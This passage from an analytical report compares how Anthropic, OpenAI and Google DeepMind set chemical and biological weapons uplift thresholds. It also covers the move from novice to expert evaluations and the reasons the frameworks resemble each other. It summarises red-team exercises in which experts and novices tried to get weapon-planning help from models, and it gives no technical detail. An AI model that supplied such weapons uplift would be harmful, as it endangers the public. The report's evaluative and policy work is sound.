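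Both patterns make sense if the model supplies specialist facts that the user has to judge. A biologist from a neighbouring field can judge many of them and so gains a lot, while a novice mostly can't. Anthropic noticed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Its STEM fellows tried to design a weapon with the model's help. They needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions, and their plans were only marginally feasible. The people who gain most may therefore be trained scientists working outside their speciality, as Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist was, but the evidence for this is thin.

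Anthropic had the same uncertainty about Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from June 2026. It judged that the model gave limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop a weapon, but was unsure how much it might speed up people who already had expertise. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. These will be harder to run than trials with novices, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and there is no obvious way to score research that has never been done before.

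### Newer tests look higher

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said that the company was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless tasks. OpenAI admitted that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. Since then, most of the new tests in developers' system cards have covered harder work.

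Anthropic now has two automated tests for its upper threshold. In one, a model has to predict how well genetic sequences will work and then design better ones. Anthropic compares the model's performance with that of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and Claude Mythos 5 did better than 90% of them at prediction. Anthropic plans to retire one of its three older tests for the lower threshold because it doubts that the results are a good guide to what would work in reality.

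OpenAI has moved in the same direction. The contents of the card for its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind-6, list research-level prediction tasks next to the older troubleshooting questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights three newer tests. In the first, a model must predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and in the second, it must invent new methods in computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated multi-week laboratory project the model can run without human help. Outside evaluators have made similar changes. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a test of writing code for a laboratory robot.

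Some new tests still cover ordinary work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. Because the agent does the interpreting, the results don't show what a novice could do with its help.

Developers have practical reasons to focus on tiers above novice uplift. Once a model scores far above experts on a written test, the test can no longer show that the model is safe. A laboratory trial would give better evidence about novices, but it takes too long to guide a release. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Companies already treat their leading models as able to help novices, so another novice trial would be unlikely to lead to new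 safeguards, though it could show whether the existing ones were necessary.

Newer tests have found limits as well as strengths. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get new ideas for biological threats from GPT-6.2 Astra, and Turner quotes them as concluding that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in novel ways. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model was highly capable in biology but not distinctly better than earlier models.

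The pandemic experts were told to use simple, open-ended questions, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. So a test of expert-level work can still be designed with novice attackers in mind, and laboratory automation makes the distinction between novices and experts even less clear. In 2026, scientists in Shanghai reported a laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and coordinate the instruments. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) thinks such systems could reduce the practical skill their users need, which novices in the Active Site trial often lacked. Experts still have to build the laboratory, prepare its materials and deal with some of its breakdowns, and nobody has measured how much a novice could do with it.

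## How alike are the thresholds, and what explains the likeness?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set their lowest thresholds around attackers far weaker than a state weapons programme. The thresholds otherwise differ a good deal, and a model could require safeguards under one company's framework without crossing either of the other two companies' thresholds.

The table covers the wording in force in early December 2026, taken from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that Google DeepMind had published nothing newer by late September.

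| Threshold | Who gets the help | Weapons | Amount of help | Compared with | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | People with basic technical backgrounds | Chemical and biological, non-novel | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, upper | A well-resourced team | Chemical and biological, novel | Replace a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
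| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Chemical and biological, known | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create one | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Novel, or also known biological ones if it works alone | Enable the expert, or do the whole job | Not stated | "Highly dangerous", for the expert route |
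| Google DeepMind, tracked | Low to medium resourced actors | All four CBRN types | Enough to create a "material risk" of attacks | A world without generative AI | Significant but not severe |
| Google DeepMind, critical | Low to medium resourced actors | All four CBRN types | Enough to add expected harm | A world without generative AI | Severe |

OpenAI's High level covers help to create a weapon, while Anthropic's lower threshold covers help to make or obtain one and also to deploy it. Read literally, OpenAI's wording would include a model that helped a novice create a weapon but not deploy it, while Anthropic's might not.

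The baselines of OpenAI and Google DeepMind look almost the same because few people used chatbots in 2021, but they will diverge. If a publisher brought out a much clearer laboratory manual in 2027, written entirely by people, it would count toward Google DeepMind's baseline, because it could exist in a world without generative AI, but not toward OpenAI's, because it wasn't available in 2021. The same model would then show less uplift against Google DeepMind's baseline than against OpenAI's.

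### Three invented models

Imagine three models, each tested without safeguards and each useful to only one kind of attacker.

The first model can guide a final-year chemistry student to a known weapon that would probably kill about 20 people. Anthropic's lower threshold probably excludes it, because 20 deaths fall well short of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level, read literally, includes it, since the student has a basic relevant background and the threshold sets no minimum harm. But OpenAI wrote the framework to deal with far larger disasters, so its staff could reasonably decide either way. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the model would probably reach the tracked level but not the critical one.

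The second model helps a virologist with a doctorate who works alone on an ordinary salary. It makes her much more likely to succeed with a known weapon that could kill thousands, but its answers are too terse for a beginner to use. Anthropic's lower threshold doesn't cover her, because she has far more than a basic technical background. OpenAI's phrase "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" would include her if "basic" meant "at least basic", but OpenAI calls these people novices, so the phrase probably excludes her. Google DeepMind's critical level does cover her if so many people like her might try that the added expected harm would be severe.

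If she is working on a highly dangerous novel weapon, the model would instead reach OpenAI's Critical level. It would probably cross Anthropic's upper threshold too. That threshold describes a well-resourced team, but a model that could replace a top specialist for one person could presumably do so for a team.

The third model gives advice that works only for people who can spend several million dollars. Its users are a wealthy group with ordinary science degrees and no laboratory experience, and they also want a known weapon that could kill thousands. Anthropic and OpenAI define the attacker by training and set no limit on money, so the model crosses both of their lower thresholds. Whether it crosses Google DeepMind's depends on the word "medium", which the company doesn't define. Anthropic gives a programme with "millions of dollars available" as its example of a well-resourced team. If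 Google DeepMind draws the line in a similar place, this group has too much money to count as medium-resourced, and the model doesn't cross the threshold.

| What the model does | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a student make a known weapon that kills about 20 | Probably below the lower threshold | High on a literal reading, but open to dispute | Probably tracked, not critical |
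| Helps a lone virologist make a known weapon that kills thousands | Below both thresholds | Probably below High | Critical, if the expected harm is large enough |
| Helps a rich, unskilled group make a known weapon that kills thousands | Lower threshold | High | Probably below both levels |

These models are unrealistically specialised. A general-purpose chatbot that could guide a science graduate through making a known weapon would very likely help the virologist and the wealthy group too, and so cross all three companies' thresholds. The differences between the thresholds matter more for models built for scientists, which may help trained people long before they help anyone else.

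They also matter when companies compare themselves with one another. Before releasing a model that has reached one of its levels, Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's public model "is at the same" level and has weaker protections. The other company has no reason to test for Google DeepMind's level, and its own rating isn't a reliable substitute. If a competitor announced that the third model was High, for example, Google DeepMind still wouldn't know whether that model had reached the critical level.

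### What comparative studies found

Anterola and colleagues compared the three companies' wording in July 2026 and found more overlap at the lower weapons threshold than at the upper one. But they called the convergence "only textual", since companies that agree on a vague phrase may not agree on how to measure it. They cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower threshold. If Anthropic has trouble applying its own threshold, outsiders can hardly use it to compare companies.

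Even the agreement between the texts depends on interpretation. Anterola and colleagues sort attackers into four classes and match all three lower thresholds to the weakest, a novice with basic STEM training. They assume that "low to medium resourced" implies a similar level of expertise, which isn't true of the virologist, who has few resources and a great deal of skill.

They may also understate how settled Anthropic's lower threshold is. They write that Anthropic called its wording a poor proxy that it would probably revise. But by their own account, Anthropic was discussing the *upper* threshold when it complained about overly literal readings, and that is the threshold it rewrote in May.

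OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cyber capabilities, but Anthropic's does not, and this affects which models require safeguards. In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber capabilities and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated network attack, completing it in six of ten attempts to GPT-5.5's two, but that result triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy.

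Gupta and colleagues see more agreement. They read the developers' frameworks as largely requiring that users be non-experts, that the model give expert-level instruction, and that its help let people reliably produce and deploy a weapon. This fairly summarizes the threshold at Amazon, where most of these researchers worked. It fits the three companies in the table less well, because none of their lower thresholds mentions reliability or expert-level instruction.

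In an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, one group of non-experts planned an attack with public tools alone, then revised the plan with a model's help on a second day. Another group had only public tools, and a third had the model from the start. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The plans made with the model sometimes received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers could confirm a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

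Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons thresholds don't cover radiological weapons, so this result alone wouldn't cross them, though OpenAI would still have to consider stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's levels do cover radiological weapons, and since the attacks in the scenarios were meant to cause at least 100 casualties, the result might reach the tracked level.

Other comparisons looked at whole frameworks. METR's *Common Elements*, as Anterola and colleagues summarise it, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve policies, conditions for halting development in eight, and some way of holding the company to account in all twelve. The policies thus have similar parts, but two policies can both have a capability threshold and set it at quite different levels. METR stressed that each policy was "unique".

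The low scores for defining acceptable risk that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 help explain the vague entries in the last column of the table of thresholds. A company that hasn't decided how much risk it will accept can't say exactly how much harm a threshold requires. The scoring measured rigour, however, so it can't show how alike the thresholds are.

### Did the companies copy one another?

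If the companies borrowed from one another, a later framework should repeat distinctive details from an earlier one. Microsoft's levels match OpenAI's 2023 Beta almost line by line. The frameworks of the three companies in the table don't match each other that closely. Anthropic may have taken the idea of defining the person by education from OpenAI, but if so, it raised the level from one introductory course to a degree.

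The companies do acknowledge one another's influence on other matters. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy. These internal reports record what a model can do and how well the protections work. In another footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly informing the five criteria it uses to choose which dangers to track. Anthropic said it had hoped its first policy would be an example from which others "might draw inspiration".

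Google DeepMind's framework has the longest list of influences, with links to pages from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, the Frontier Model Forum and the British government. The company therefore had access to its competitors' descriptions of a novice but kept its own description of someone with limited resources, which is good evidence that it didn't simply copy them.

One of the criteria that OpenAI credits partly to Meta may still have favoured novices. Under it, OpenAI tracks an outcome only if the attacker couldn't have achieved it with older tools at the same scale and for the same cost. A known weapon made by a novice easily meets this criterion, but one made by an expert who could already make it doesn't, unless the model lets the expert work much more cheaply or on a much larger scale. OpenAI introduced the criterion in the same revision that removed its level for helping experts with known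 weapons. Meta may therefore have helped indirectly to make novices OpenAI's lowest level, but this is an inference. OpenAI gave a different reason for removing the expert level, and it had written its novice level before Meta had a framework.

### Official words and convenient volunteers

If official vocabulary explained the likeness, companies should have changed their wording soon after governments published theirs. xAI did, but the three companies in the table kept their own descriptions of the attacker after the EU's Code of Practice appeared. Anthropic has since deliberately avoided legal language in its policy, explaining in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than a definition from any statute. Governments are probably the source of the CBRN grouping, though.

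Alternatively, companies may have chosen novices because students are easy to recruit for experiments. If so, the thresholds should describe people a university could easily supply, and companies should have planned their trials at about the time they set the thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, which mentions an introductory biology course and a sample test on undergraduates, fits both predictions fairly well.

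But the sample test also included biologists with doctorates, and OpenAI soon recruited 50 of them for a real study, so experts were available, at least for a few hours of written work. Novices can also be hard to find, because too much training disqualifies them. For the nuclear part of their study, for example, Gupta and colleagues accepted only people who had taken at most two courses in nuclear science.

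Google DeepMind's wording fits this explanation worst. In 2025 the company replaced non-experts, who are fairly easy to recruit, with a group defined by resources, and then still relied partly on a trial with novices. If it had chosen its threshold for its testers' convenience, it would probably have kept non-experts.

Ease of testing in general did matter to OpenAI, which tracks a danger only if it can measure the relevant ability. But there seems to be no public evidence that recruitment in particular influenced any of the thresholds. It may better explain why they have lasted, though this too is an inference. Trials with novices are slow and expensive, but researchers have now run several, and METR expects trials with expert teams to be even harder. A company that moved its lowest threshold to experts would probably have less evidence for applying it.

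### Shared advisers or shared reasoning?

Companies with the same advisers should adopt similar ideas within a year or so of each other, each in its own words. The first three novice thresholds fit this pattern, since they all appeared within ten months. The companies certainly shared contacts. OpenAI lists academic researchers, independent specialists, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government among its sources of feedback. Anthropic credited METR with introducing the general approach, and Google DeepMind cites both METR and the Forum.

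Over ten weeks in early 2025, the three companies changed how they dealt with experts in different ways. Google DeepMind dropped a level for helping experts with novel threats, OpenAI dropped one for helping them with known threats, and Anthropic added a threshold for expert teams. This fits badly with shared advisers as an explanation, because they should also have led the companies to make similar changes later.

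If the same people advised all three companies about experts, either their advice varied or the companies didn't follow it. Outsiders can't tell which, because the conversations were private. Their privacy also makes the shared-adviser explanation hard to refute, so it deserves less credit for fitting the earlier dates.

If the likeness comes from shared reasoning about risk, a more specific pattern should appear, in which the companies agree where the argument is strong, disagree where it is weak, and give similar reasons in different words. This is roughly what happened. The actor-pool argument is strongest for novices and known biological weapons, and all three companies cover that combination. The companies differ on experts, nuclear weapons and small attacks, where the argument gives much less guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave nearly the same reason for worrying about novices.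 Google DeepMind's reason in 2024, that amateurs mostly lacked knowledge, is compatible with theirs but doesn't mention how many amateurs there are.

Reasoning about risk explains the timing of changes less well. If it had kept shaping the thresholds, new evidence should sometimes have changed them. OpenAI kept its novice level after its own 2024 study found larger gains for experts, although that result was too weak to require a change. In 2026 Anthropic added a minimum level of harm to its lower threshold, but less than eight weeks later Google DeepMind added a level for less severe harm. Neither company cited a new finding about how much damage a novice could do.

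Of the five explanations, shared reasoning probably accounts for most of the agreement about novices, while borrowing better explains the frameworks' similar structure. The companies read much of the same biosecurity research, consulted some of the same organisations and could read each other's policies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that novices are the right place to start than if each had reached that conclusion independently.
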